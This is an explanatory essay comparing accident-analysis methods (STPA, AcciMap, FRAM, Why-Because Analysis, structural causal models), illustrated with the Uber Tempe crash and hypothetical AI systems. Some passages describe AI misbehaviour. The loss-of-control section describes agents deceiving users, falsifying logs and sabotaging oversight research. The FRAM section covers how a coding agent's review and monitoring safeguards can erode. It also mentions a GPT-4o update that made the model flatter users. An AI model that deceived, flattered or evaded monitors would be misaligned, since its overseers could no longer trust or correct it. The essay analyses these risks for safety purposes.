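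Stanton published this conclusion before the NTSB's final report, whose findings make it doubtful. The operator got almost no warning, her supervisors rarely looked at the video, and Arizona received no safety plan, all of which are failures of feedback. Stanton also wrote that Uber's engineers had disabled Volvo's braking because they feared false alarms. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that the reasons were radar interference and competing commands to the brakes. An analyst who attributes the wrong belief to a controller will probably recommend the wrong remedy, since correcting a belief about false alarms would not fix radar interference.

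### When the controller has learned its job

The first three steps of STPA need little change if the controller is a trained model. A constraint or an unsafe control action describes what a controller must or must not do, regardless of how it works inside. The fourth step is harder, because the analyst has to identify the incorrect process model that led to the unsafe action.

Uber's software stored a label and a predicted path for each object, so the NTSB could print its process model as a table. If a single neural network had turned sensor readings directly into steering and braking commands, investigators would have had only the readings, the weights and the commands. Both the process model and the control algorithm would have been implicit in the weights, so investigators could not easily have told whether an error lay in the model of the road or in the decision based on it. They would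 have had to infer the process model by changing the inputs and observing the response, or by examining the network's activations.

Retraining can also unintentionally change the process model, as the experiments with insecure code show. The analyst therefore has to include the developer in the control structure, as a controller whose commands are updates to the model. For example, OpenAI's unsafe control action was to release an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. OpenAI's process model was the belief that the update was an improvement, and the company's main feedback came from a trial with users who liked being flattered.

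A learned controller's process model may also be wrong without any sign of the error. When a wheel-speed sensor breaks, it may send no reading or an impossible one, which a computer can detect. But a classifier usually returns a label even for an object unlike any in its training data. Engineers therefore need feedback that does not depend on the same training, such as a direct measurement of whether an object is moving into the lane. In Tempe, the changing labels were at least a warning sign, but Uber had not designed the software to use them as one.

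In Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, the system being analysed changes its own configuration while running. One part, the managing system, monitors another part and adjusts it. The managing system has a store of knowledge about the equipment, the environment and its own goals, which Diemert and Weber treat as a process model shared by several controllers. They classify adaptations by how they affect safety and how far engineers can check them in advance:

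- Type 0 adaptations do not affect safety-critical functions.
- In Type I, the system chooses from options that engineers have shown to be safe in all conditions.
- In Type II, each option is safe only in certain conditions, so the system must check those conditions first.
- In Type III, engineers cannot list the options or show them to be safe in advance, so the system has to assess them as it runs.

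Diemert and Weber found 8 unsafe control actions in a simple water heater, 29 in a wireless sensor network and 45 in an underwater vehicle. In one scenario, the managing system detects that a sensor on the underwater vehicle has slowed down, but its stored model of how speed affects accuracy is wrong. It therefore makes the vehicle go too fast, and the measurements become unreliable.

Self-adaptive systems don't have to learn from data, but a model that retrains itself during use would probably be Type III, because nobody can list its future versions. Diemert and Weber's results are good evidence that analysts can apply STPA to self-adaptive systems, but weaker evidence that they will find most of the hazards. Diemert and Weber did the analyses themselves and recorded only one or two scenarios for each unsafe control action, because there were so many possible combinations. They also note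 that different analysts may draw different control structures for the same system, which affects every later step of the analysis.

### Harms outside the model

In 2022, Dobbe criticised AI safety research for concentrating on the technical parts of AI systems. His chapter applies seven lessons from Leveson's work to AI, the first being that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. He gives the example of a model that predicts crime. Developers can reduce the bias in its predictions, but officers who use it may still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already police heavily. Those arrests then become training data for the next model. An analyst who examines only the model will miss this loop.

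Dobbe also lists four conditions for control. A controller needs a goal that includes safety constraints, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it and a model of it. He applies these to a scandal in the Netherlands, where the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk classification system. The system influenced decisions about families, but it used illegitimate inputs and didn't represent the harm a false accusation would do to them. Dobbe argues that if the model of the process had included this harm, officials could have set constraints against it, such as a proper way to contest a decision.

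The example shows that STAMP can describe harms very different from a crash. But it assumes that officials were mainly missing information. If they knew what a false accusation did to a family and considered that harm acceptable, a better process model would not have changed their decisions.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried STPA on three real AI applications: a linear regression model that warns clinicians about sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement learning system that chooses insulin doses, and image generators used to make storyboards for videos. The main concepts and steps worked for all three, but needed adapting where a model was opaque, acted autonomously or produced complex outputs. A linear model needed less adapting than an image generator. The resulting guideline, PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), covers how a company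 develops a system as well as how people use it.

Deciding what counts as a loss can be harder for AI than for an aircraft, because everybody agrees that a plane crash is a loss, but people disagree about whether and when an AI-generated image causes harm. STPA lets stakeholders choose which outcomes count as losses, but it does not settle their disagreements. Rismani and colleagues report that the analysis helped them find hazards that build up from separate problems and trace a harm to the people who could reduce it. They worked closely with developers, including eight months of monthly meetings for the insulin project. An outside auditor may not have that access and may therefore get worse results.

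### When AI is the thing being controlled

An AI system can be a controller, as in Tempe, or the process that people are trying to control. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) cover both roles in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They compiled AI-related prompts for each part of a control loop to help analysts find ways people could lose control. Their worked example is an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. One of their main points is that a system could become hazardous even if every AI in it operates exactly as its developers trained it to.

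The framework covers only a simple control system during operation. Barrett and colleagues have not yet fully addressed groups of AI agents, systems that modify their own training, or systems without a single controller. They also leave out alignment, the problem of giving an AI the right goals. They consider it an open question whether the framework would work for AI with general or superhuman abilities.

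"Loss of control" has two meanings here. In STAMP, people lose control whenever the system leaves its safety constraints, so every accident is a loss of control. The International AI Safety Report, which Barrett and colleagues quote, uses the phrase more narrowly for AI that operates outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". STPA's long record with accidents is not evidence that it can prevent loss of control in this narrower sense.

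Work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also used Leveson's diagrams as a starting point. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay named after Leveson's book, is a personal account by someone who modelled loss-of-control risks there in 2024. The essay, which corresponds to a talk at a 2026 conference, explains the approach but gives no results from the institute's modelling. An analyst examines how each controller senses, understands, decides and acts. For example, a company that deploys an AI agent observes it through logs, so falsified logs would leave the company with a wrong process model. A regulator might have good information but too few staff to analyse it.

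The essay's main point is that a capable AI agent can act on the controllers above it. It might deceive its users, sabotage the research used to oversee it or influence the politicians who regulate it. This could weaken oversight and make further interference easier. Automating AI research could also weaken oversight, even if no AI interferes deliberately, because fewer people would be able to notice or report a problem.

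A capable AI agent might try to change what its controller believes, which a component like an aircraft brake cannot do. Leveson's diagrams can include false feedback, and Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to consider adversaries who tamper with feedback, but analysts usually imagine an outsider doing this. When the controlled process is a capable agent, they would have to treat it as a possible adversary, and could not assume that authority runs only from top to bottom.

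### What the analyst has to choose

Leveson and Thomas describe a system as "an abstraction conceived by the analyst" and recommend drawing its boundary around whatever the designers can partly control. This is close to Rasmussen's rule of stopping where a remedy is available, and it has the same weakness, because different people can control different things. The brick median in Tempe was part of the environment to an Uber engineer but part of the system to the city. Stanton even listed the police, who had not detected and arrested the intoxicated pedestrian. That is a failure to enforce a constraint, but if the analysis includes it, it is hard to say what the analysis should exclude.

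STAMP therefore still has a stop-rule, but an analyst who uses it has to state the system's boundary explicitly. If a police department analysed its crime-prediction software and left out its own patrols, a critic could point to the omission. This is better than tracing causes back and stopping without saying why.

The method also gives no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas describe STPA as a worst-case analysis, so analysts list an unsafe control action even if a backup would probably prevent the accident. They argue that engineers can calculate failure probabilities only for things that fail at random, which software and people do not. In their example of a wrong estimate, the maker of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries estimated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

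This is a good reason to distrust many published probabilities, but engineers sometimes cannot avoid using them. Uber's one-second delay was a compromise between braking for nothing and failing to brake for a person. Engineers using STPA would list both as unsafe control actions. They would also find that the delay was safe only if the operator was paying attention, and acting on that might have prevented this accident. But they could not use STPA to set the confidence threshold for hard braking, because that depends on how often each kind of error happens and how much harm it does. Probabilities are also more meaningful for a learned component than this argument implies. A classifier with fixed weights may not fail at random, but engineers can still measure how often it mislabels people on a representative sample of roads. They could use STPA to find the situations that matter and then measure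 error rates there.

### Is a loop only a longer chain?

Hollnagel called STAMP a "composite linear" method. Leveson replied that it is a model and not a method, and that it is not linear, because it includes feedback loops and does not treat losses as chains of failures. But there is a simple argument that a loop is a chain after all. Suppose a thermostat adjusts a heater once a minute. T₁ is the room's temperature in the first minute, S is the setting, h₁ is the warming from the heater, c₁ is the cooling from outside, and k is how strongly the heater responds:

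h₁ = k(S − T₁)

T₂ = T₁ + h₁ − c₁

The new temperature T₂ then determines h₂, which helps determine T₃, and so on. Written out over time, the loop becomes the sequence T₁ → h₁ → T₂ → h₂ → T₃, in which no value affects an earlier one.

The argument is correct, so STAMP does not need circular causation. Leveson and Thomas's loss scenarios are often chains of events too. In one of them, the aircraft lands on a wet runway, the wheels slide without spinning fast enough, the computer does not register the landing, and the brakes stay off. Leveson accepts that people can describe any accident as a chain of events, although she thinks this greatly oversimplifies what happened.

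But a record of events contains less than the equations do. On a given night, a heater on a timer could happen to give out exactly as much heat each minute as the thermostat's heater would have. The two sequences of events would be identical, but on a colder night only the thermostat's heater would have produced more heat. To know this, an investigator needs the rule connecting temperature to heat, which a control model includes. Preventing the next accident also requires that rule, because conditions will be different.

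Listing the events also becomes impractical when a feedback loop runs for years. Leveson uses a diagram of such loops to explain part of the Columbia disaster. Successful shuttle launches raised expectations, which increased the pressure to launch more. Meanwhile, the programme lost 40 percent of its purchasing power in a decade, and NASA reduced its safety work. Accidents did not follow immediately, so the cuts seemed harmless and further cuts became easier to justify. The diagram shows the direction of each influence but not its size. It fits on one page, whereas a chain of events would have to include more than a hundred launches, nearly all of them successful.

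## How can normal work add up to an accident?

NASA's safety cuts before the loss of Columbia looked reasonable at the time. Three researchers have proposed different explanations of how decisions like these can end in disaster. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, blamed the structure of certain technologies. Jens Rasmussen blamed the pressures people work under, and Erik Hollnagel blamed the small adjustments people make to get a job done.

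### Complexity and tight coupling

Perrow built his theory on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The pumps that fed the steam generators stopped, and the backup pumps could not deliver water because somebody had left their valves closed after maintenance. Pressure rose in the reactor. A relief valve opened, as it should, but stuck open and let cooling water escape. To the operators, the valve appeared shut because the indicator light showed the command sent to the valve, not its actual position. They thought there was too much water in the system and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

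In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that small failures like these become disasters in systems with two properties. One is interactive complexity, where parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. The other is tight coupling, where steps follow each other so quickly, and with so little slack, that people have no time to think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since staff usually have time to fix a timetable error. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so Perrow expected it to have an accident sooner or later. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare.

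Perrow also thought that no organisation could manage such a system well, because complexity requires giving operators the freedom to investigate, while tight coupling requires them to follow a plan immediately. Todd La Porte and other researchers at Berkeley disagreed. They had studied US aircraft carriers, where crews follow a strict hierarchy in routine work but defer to whoever has the relevant expertise when flight operations become intense.

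Perrow placed industries on his scales of complexity and coupling by judgement, so it is hard to test whether these properties predict accidents. Designers can also change how complex a system is for its operators. After Three Mile Island, US regulators required plants to show the actual position of relief valves. That display would have made the interaction much easier to understand without simplifying the reactor, so the accident was less inevitable than the theory implies.

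Tight coupling is easy to find in AI systems. Popchanovska and colleagues note that a model's output can pass quickly through automated steps into decisions that are hard to reverse. In Tempe, the one-second delay in Uber's software used up most of the time left for braking.

Perrow did not count the Bhopal gas leak as a normal accident, because the plant's safeguards had failed through ordinary neglect. His theory does not explain how a company comes to neglect so many safeguards at once.

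### Drifting towards a boundary

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) argued that the organisations involved in Bhopal, Chernobyl and other disasters had moved steadily towards an accident under pressure to cut costs. He cited court reports as evidence that the disasters were not coincidences of independent errors.

Rasmussen pictured all the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. The company goes bankrupt beyond the first, people have more work than they will accept beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third. Managers push work away from bankruptcy, and workers look for easier ways to do it, so both push it towards the safety boundary. People are always trying small variations, which he compared to the random movement of gas molecules, and the two pressures give these variations a direction. A safety campaign pushes work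 back from the boundary, but only while somebody keeps the campaign going.

People can cross the boundary without noticing because well-designed systems have several defences. Suppose workers at a factory make ten dangerous mistakes a year, and three people check the work independently, each missing one mistake in ten. One mistake in a thousand gets past all three, so the factory can expect one accident a century. If one checker stops checking, the factory can expect one accident a decade, and that checker will probably see no difference for years. If a second checker then stops, the factory can expect an accident every year. Whether the second checker can safely skip the work depends on what the first is doing, and each may be unaware that the other has stopped.

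Rasmussen illustrated this with the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. But the shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies had sent overweight loads, and the company had let too many passengers on board, all of which make a ship less stable. Schedulers had also moved the ferry to Zeebrugge, where the berth required a different docking procedure, and managers had put the crew under time pressure. These people worked in different departments and companies, and none of them could see how all their decisions combined.

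He concluded that if one "root cause" had been absent, another would very likely have triggered the accident at a different time. This is plausible for the Herald, because other ships of the same company had already sailed with their doors open. Workers can rarely follow every rule to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by doing so. After an accident, investigators can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule.

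The theory is harder to support as a general law. Rasmussen drew his examples from disasters, so he left out organisations that drifted and then corrected themselves. He also gave no way to measure how far an organisation is from the boundary. And the boundary is often visible to somebody. Kroll and colleagues find that people knew about the hazards behind past disasters but did not act on them, for social, political and economic reasons. The company's captains had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the bow doors were closed, and managers had refused. The light would have fitted the remedy Rasmussen favoured, which was to make the boundary visible to the people working near it and let them learn to cope with it.

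Uber's test programme fits the model fairly well. The switch to one operator per vehicle saved labour, and watching television on a phone made a dull job easier. Each made the other more dangerous, because a second operator could have watched the road or objected to the phone. But Uber's managers had caught operators using phones before, so they could see at least part of the risk.

### Charting the decisions behind an accident

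Rasmussen and Inge Svedung developed the AcciMap, a chart of the decisions that contributed to an accident. It has six levels, with government at the top and equipment and surroundings at the bottom, and arrows show how decisions at one level influenced events at another. In their example, a truck slides off a narrow, snowy road and spills oil into a drinking-water reservoir. The driver's speed is near the bottom, below the company's delivery schedule, the road maintenance budget and national transport policy. Most of the people who made these decisions were doing their ordinary jobs, and the accident was a side effect of their work.

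The latest guidelines divide the analysis into ten steps, according to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*. Before looking for contributing factors, the analyst draws an "ActorMap" of the people and organisations involved.

Stanton and his colleagues drew an AcciMap of the Tempe crash with 19 actors and 39 decisions, actions and events. They added two levels above government, for national committees and international influences. These are some of the main links, with neighbouring levels combined:

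| Level | Contributing factor | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| International and national bodies | There were no standards for designing or testing vehicle automation | Uber had no technical guidance, and regulation was inadequate |
| Government and regulators | California revoked the registrations of Uber's vehicles in a dispute over permits, and Arizona's governor encouraged Uber to test there | Uber set up its test programme in Arizona |
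| Company management and local government | The city's median looked like a crossing, and the signs against crossing were small and unlit | The woman crossed there, on her direct route to a homeless shelter |
| Technical and operational management | Operators worked alone on eight-hour shifts and had to make notes on a tablet; engineers had disabled Volvo's braking | The operator had several reasons to look away, and Volvo's system could not brake |
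| Driving, equipment and environment | The operator looked up too late, and the woman was impaired | The vehicle hit her |

The chart led to 21 possible recommendations, including a fence on the median and a second operator with a separate set of controls. In *Actor Map and AcciMap*, Stanton and Salmon (2020) argue that this approach moves attention from the driver and pedestrian to wider influences that were "necessary for the collision to occur".

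"Necessary" is too strong for some of these influences. Uber might have ignored an international standard if one had existed, especially a voluntary one. An arrow on an AcciMap shows that the analyst believes one thing influenced another, but not how strong the influence was or how to check it. The analyst also decides which actors to include, and can include only what people have already discovered. Stanton relied on the NTSB's short preliminary report and news articles, so he could not include the one-second delay or the discarded tracking histories.

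An AcciMap also doesn't show drift, the process at the centre of Rasmussen's theory. It would look the same whether Uber had always used one operator or had recently gone from two to one. Stanton suggests combining AcciMaps with diagrams of feedback loops. Some researchers have tried to add numbers instead. *Data-driven risk assessment framework for railway operation accidents* used AcciMap's levels to extract risk factors from railway incident records and put them into a Bayesian network, a model of how the probability of one factor depends on others. AI can also help draw the charts. Fowler, de Oliveira and Cardoso Júnior (2025) explored this use with a past air accident in *Air Accident Analysis with AI*.

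### Small variations in a hospital

Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), the subject of his 2012 book, starts with how people normally do a job. The analyst divides the job into functions, meaning activities such as "read a brain scan", and describes each one by up to six aspects:

| Aspect | Meaning | Example for reading a brain scan |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function or what it transforms | A new scan |
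| Output | What the function produces | A signed report |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The scan is complete |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up | The radiologist's attention |
| Control | What regulates it | The order of the waiting list |
| Time | Limits on when it happens or how long it takes | The patient needs a report within 60 minutes |

Two functions are coupled if the output of one provides an aspect of the other. For example, if a learned triage tool moves suspicious scans to the top of the waiting list, its output controls the order in which the radiologist reads them.

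The analyst then considers how each function varies from day to day. Hollnagel thinks people constantly adjust their work because they never have quite enough time, information or equipment. The adjustments are approximate, but they usually work. Functional resonance happens when several variations coincide and reinforce each other, so the outcome varies far more than any single function does. Hollnagel took the name from physics, where small pushes at the right moments can make a swing go very high.

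A hypothetical hospital shows how this could happen. Reading a scan takes 10 minutes. A scan that the tool has flagged normally waits 5 minutes, and an unflagged one waits 20. A patient with a brain bleed arrives, and three things may vary:

- The tool may fail to flag the bleed because the patient has an implanted device. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* describes a real tool that works less well on such patients, mainly because metal disturbs the image.
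- The radiologist may hold an unflagged report for 15 minutes in case the tool produces a late result. In *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, a participant described holding reports for a few hours so as not to miss additional data.
- The evening may be busy, which doubles both waiting times and leaves less of the 60 minutes to spare.

| What varies | Minutes until the report |
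|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 |
| Report held | 15 |
| Busy evening | 20 |
| Report held, busy evening | 20 |
| Missed flag | 30 |
| Missed flag, report held | 45 |
| Missed flag, busy evening | 50 |
| All three | 65 |

The variations break the 60-minute limit only when all three occur together. Separately, they add 15, 0 and 5 minutes, so someone who studied them one at a time would expect a total of 35 minutes instead of 65. They reinforce each other because the missed flag exposes the patient to the long queue and to the radiologist's cautious habit, neither of which matters much for a flagged scan. Tests of the tool alone would find only an occasional missed flag, which might be well within its permitted error rate.

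Another radiologist might not hold reports at all. In *Human-AI Interaction With AI-Assisted Tumor Overlays in Pediatric Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, the same AI tool hardly changed one radiologist's average time but slowed another down. An analyst therefore has to observe how people use a tool.

### Is FRAM linear underneath?

Leveson thinks FRAM offers much less than Hollnagel claims. Hollnagel has written that sociotechnical systems cannot be decomposed, but she points out that dividing work into functions and drawing lines between them is decomposition. She finds his diagrams almost identical to those of SADT, a method from the 1960s, except that his use hexagons instead of rectangles. She thinks FRAM describes a system but provides no way to analyse it.

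Leveson also argues that resonance only offers a new explanation of how one event leads to the next, so the chain of events remains. Hollnagel describes the outcomes of resonance as "noncausal (emergent) and nonlinear (disproportionate)". Leveson replies that he himself identifies variability as their cause, and that he confuses disproportionate effects with causes that don't form a sequence.

The hospital example supports her on both points. The delay is out of proportion to its causes, but influence runs one way, from the tool to the queue to the report. Each of the three variations also passes the but-for test, because removing any one of them would get the report signed in time. But a FRAM diagram can contain feedback loops, so the method is not always causally linear. If unrolling a loop over time makes FRAM linear, it makes STAMP linear as well.

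Leveson also objects to Hollnagel's claim that success and failure happen in the same way, arguing that different results must have different explanations. Both can be right about the hospital, where the radiologist holds reports on good evenings as well as bad ones. Leveson is more clearly right that FRAM is not a general theory of accidents, because brakes that fail after their fluid leaks out were not making an approximate adjustment.

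Her doubts about whether FRAM works on complex systems are weaker. She had no experience with the method and could not find a published example for a complex real system. *Paediatric mass casualty response through the lens of Functional Resonance Analytical Methodology* has since used it to examine how a children's hospital responded to the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, and the hospital redesigned its major incident plan. *The functional resonance analysis method in healthcare* reviewed 33 studies and found that users mainly value FRAM for comparing "work-as-imagined", the version in the guidelines, with "work-as-done", what staff actually do. For example, *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements* cites a study in which time pressure and interruptions led staff to skip or rush double-checks of medication. These studies show that FRAM helps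 people describe work accurately, which Leveson did not deny, but they are weaker evidence that it predicts accidents.

Some users have also tried to make FRAM quantitative. In 2017, Riccardo Patriarca and colleagues published a version that scores variability and uses random simulation to find critical couplings. In the hospital example, suppose the tool misses 5 percent of bleeds, one evening in five is busy, and the radiologist holds reports on a third of evenings. If these are independent, about one bleed in 300 gets a late report. If the radiologist always holds reports on busy evenings, the figure triples to one in 100. Such an analysis needs estimates, which can be hard to make. *Beyond Resource Expansion*, which used an "improved" FRAM to study sudden increases in demand on hospitals, acknowledges that the six aspects are difficult to evaluate quantitatively.

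The quality of a FRAM analysis also depends on how the analyst applies the method. Stanton included a FRAM analysis of the Tempe crash, in which 7 of 13 functions did not work as safety required, including reading the sign, warning the operator and monitoring the road. This analysis is close to a traditional list of failures, and it contains little about how those functions varied on the many evenings when nobody was hurt.

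### An AI agent that writes its developer's code

Popchanovska and colleagues see a use for FRAM when a plausible but wrong AI output passes through several steps that each work as intended. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a hypothetical AI company where an agent writes code for the company's own systems. A developer gives the agent a task, and automated checks and a human reviewer decide whether to accept its code. A separate monitoring system examines the agent's work after each session, sometimes after the reviewer has accepted the code. The researchers found four ways these safeguards could weaken even if none failed.

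One way this can happen resembles Rasmussen's drift. The same company policies control the developer, the agent, the reviewer and the monitoring. Over several months, staff might grant more exceptions to the agent's permissions and remove alerts that have never caught anything, while the amount of code grows faster than the time available to review it. Each change makes sense on its own, but they all weaken control in response to the same pressures, so a problem that gets past one safeguard becomes more likely to get past the rest. Carlucci and colleagues separately analyzed published safety frameworks and found that the frameworks describe the safeguards but do not specify who keeps the policies behind them up to date.

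A sudden change can have a similar effect. If the company replaces the agent's model overnight, the monitoring will still be calibrated to the old model.

The third problem is a feedback loop. The agent reads existing code before writing more, and over time it will have written much of that code, including the tests. If the agent has a systematic bias, the tests may come to share that bias. The fourth problem is that the agent explains its code to the reviewer, who may then check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently. Giving the reviewer more time would not necessarily help, because a careful reviewer also reads the explanation.

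These problems depend on how people use the model and what they stop checking, so tests of the model alone would not reveal them. But Carlucci and colleagues have not shown that the problems occur in practice. They worked from public documents, so they analysed work-as-imagined, and used a language model to suggest candidate patterns. By contrast, *Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems* based its FRAM on 28 observations of hospital wound care, to work out what an assistive robot would need to do.

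AI agents also conflict with two of FRAM's assumptions. FRAM normally assumes that technology varies little, but an agent's output varies a lot, so Carlucci and colleagues had to override this assumption. FRAM also assumes that variation comes from people and machines working as well as they can in imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately avoided monitoring would violate this second assumption, although none of the four patterns requires such an agent.

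AI companies could check for drift with records they probably already have. Carlucci and colleagues recommend tracking the number and age of permission exceptions, the amount of agent-written code relative to reviewers' capacity, and the time between an alert and a response. They want companies to publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence, since details of gaps in monitoring could help an attacker.

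## Can counterfactual tests cope with many interacting causes?

In the hospital example, the scan report would have been signed in time if any one of the three variations had been absent. This is a counterfactual claim, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. The but-for test depends entirely on such claims, which nobody can check by observation. The test also gives the wrong answer when two causes are each enough to produce the harm, because removing only one of them would not prevent it.

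### Lewis and the nearest possible world

In 1748 David Hume wrote of cause and effect that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Philosophers made little use of this idea until David Lewis explained what makes a counterfactual true. In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) compared the actual world with other possible worlds, meaning complete ways things might have gone. He wrote A □→ C for "if A were true, C would be true". When A is possible, this is true if some world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A but not C. Closeness is overall similarity, both in the laws of nature and in particular facts.

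To find out whether the Tempe operator's inattention mattered, we imagine a world that matches ours until a few seconds before the crash, when she looks up. The usual laws determine what happens next. We do not also change the past to explain why she looked up, for example by putting a colleague beside her. Lewis excluded this "backtracking" because it can make two effects of a common cause look like cause and effect, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains.

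Lewis said that e depends causally on c when both happened and e would not have happened without c. This is the but-for test. He thought that every event that passes it is a cause, but that some causes fail it. In the encyclopedia's example, two assassins take aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him, and the other sees this and holds fire. If the first had not taken aim, the second would have shot the dictator, so the first assassin's taking aim fails the test even though it caused the death. Lewis therefore counted c as a cause of e if a chain of such dependences leads from c to e. Here, the bullet's flight depended on the first assassin's taking aim, and the death depended on the bullet's flight, because the second assassin had given up by the time the bullet was in the air.

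The chains create another problem, because the first event in a chain may not cause the last. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) discusses a boy with a non-fatal illness whose doctor treats him on Monday. Tuesday's doctor therefore doesn't treat him. A second dose would have killed him. Monday's treatment caused Tuesday's doctor to do nothing, and doing nothing kept the boy alive. But Monday's treatment did not keep him alive, since he would have survived without it.

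Accident investigators need answers to two questions that Lewis left open. He set aside cases in which two processes were each enough to produce the effect and neither stopped the other, because he thought people had no clear judgement about them. He also declined to explain how people single out one cause as "the" cause, a practice he called "invidious discrimination".

### A graph instead of a chain

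Peter Ladkin and his colleagues at Bielefeld University turned Lewis's theory into a working method, Why-Because Analysis. The analyst lists facts that might matter, identifies the event that did the damage, and works backwards from it. For each suspected link from A to B, the analyst asks whether B would still have occurred if A had not, with everything else the same. If not, A is a "necessary causal factor" of B, and the analyst draws an arrow from A to B.

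*An Example of Why-Because Analysis* applies the method to the airliner that overran the runway in Warsaw, hit an earth bank and burned, killing a pilot and a passenger. Three causal paths led to the aircraft's failure to stop, and two of them began with the same weather front. The front produced wind shear, and a warning about this led the crew to land 20 knots faster. It also covered the runway with water, which reduced the braking force. The third path was the delay before the spoilers, reverse thrust and wheel brakes worked.

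Ladkin and Loer's *Analysing Aviation Accidents Using WB-Analysis* also identifies the runway surface and the position of the earth bank as causal factors. The official report mentioned both but did not cite them as causes. This result is useful because an airport can move an earth bank, whereas it has no control over the weather.

The test gives no clear answer for the passenger, who died of carbon monoxide poisoning while unconscious in his seat. To remove the gas, the analyst has to imagine a smaller fire, then a gentler impact, then perhaps a slower landing, until it is doubtful that there would have been an accident. The analysis therefore relies on the pathologist's finding. Lewis would probably have objected that imagining these earlier changes is backtracking. But even if the only difference were clean air in the cabin, somebody would still have to judge whether the man would have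 survived his injuries.

The test also fails for the damage to the aircraft, because the impact and the fire were each enough to damage it. Ladkin and Loer recommend recognising such cases and handling them individually. That is workable for a single case like this, but an analyst facing several redundant safeguards that are all faulty would want a general rule.

Bielefeld University's *Why-Because Analysis*, a one-page summary, includes a second test that helps to find missing factors: would the effect have been inevitable if all its listed causes were present? Both tests should make the method more objective. In *Checking and Comparison of WB-Graphs*, Ladkin (2005) reports the claim that different groups will reach more or less the same conclusions, except where they interpret the list of facts differently. He also proposes ways to compare their graphs. This exception is large, because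 much of what Rasmussen worried about happens while investigators are deciding what the facts are.

### Writing an accident as equations

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl use equations instead of Lewis's comparison of possible worlds. Their *Causes and Explanations* describes structural causal models, in which factors outside the model determine the exogenous variables and equations determine the endogenous ones. Each equation represents a separate mechanism and works like an assignment in a computer program, so the left side takes its value from the right side but not the other way round.

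An intervention, written X ← x, replaces the equation for X with the fixed value x and leaves the other equations unchanged. This assumes modularity, meaning that the other equations still hold after the change, which may not be true where people and AI systems adapt to each other. Halpern and Pearl also mostly restrict themselves to models without feedback.

A simplified model of the Tempe crash has six endogenous variables, each of which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false:

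- D: the operator is looking at her phone.
- P: there is no second operator.
- V: Volvo's emergency braking is off.
- S: Uber's software does not brake in time.
- N: nobody is watching the road.
- K: the vehicle kills the woman.

The last two depend on the others:

N = min(D, P)

K = min(N, V, S)

The minimum is 1 only if every variable in the brackets is 1. The woman's crossing and the dark road belong to the background. On the night of the crash all six variables were 1, and the equations show what each intervention would have changed:

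| Intervention | Is nobody watching? (N) | Does the woman die? (K) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| D ← 0: the operator watches the road | 0 | 0 |
| P ← 0: Uber adds a second operator | 0 | 0 |
| V ← 0: Volvo's braking is on | 1 | 0 |
| S ← 0: Uber's software brakes in time | 1 | 0 |

All four omissions pass the but-for test, including the two by Uber's managers and engineers rather than by the operator or the software. The number of interacting causes is not a problem for the test here.

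The result depends on the assumptions in the equations. One is that a second operator would have been watching. Another is that Volvo's braking would have saved the woman, which Volvo's simulations suggest is likely but not certain. The equations also assume that somebody could have switched on Volvo's braking without affecting Uber's sensors, although the companies said that the two radars used the same frequencies. Halpern considers it an advantage that people who disagree about a cause have to argue about which model is better. An engineer who doubts the assumption about the radars can add an equation for the interference and see whether the result changes.

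### When two errors are each enough

Suppose a hospital calls patients in for urgent treatment only if two trained models both flag them, one from a scan and the other from a blood test. The hospital requires both flags to limit false alarms. Both models miss a seriously ill patient, whose treatment is therefore late. Let A = 1 if the scan model misses the patient, B = 1 if the blood-test model does, and L = 1 if treatment is late:

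L = max(A, B)

If either the scan model or the blood-test model alone had been right, treatment would still have been late. Neither error therefore passes the but-for test, although treatment would have been on time if both models had been right.

Halpern and Pearl's solution is to apply the but-for test after changing something else. They published their definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005. It divides the endogenous variables into two groups. Z contains the suspected cause X and the variables on the path from X to the effect E, and W contains the rest. In the 2005 version, X = x is an actual cause of E if it meets these conditions:

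- AC1: X = x and E both actually happened.
- AC2(a): for some other value x′ of X and some values w of W, E does not happen. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w] not-E.
- AC2(b): if X has its actual value, E still happens when any of the variables in W take the values w and any of those in Z keep their actual values z*. In symbols, [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z*] E, for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z.
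- AC3: X = x contains nothing superfluous. If it combines several events, no smaller combination meets the other conditions.

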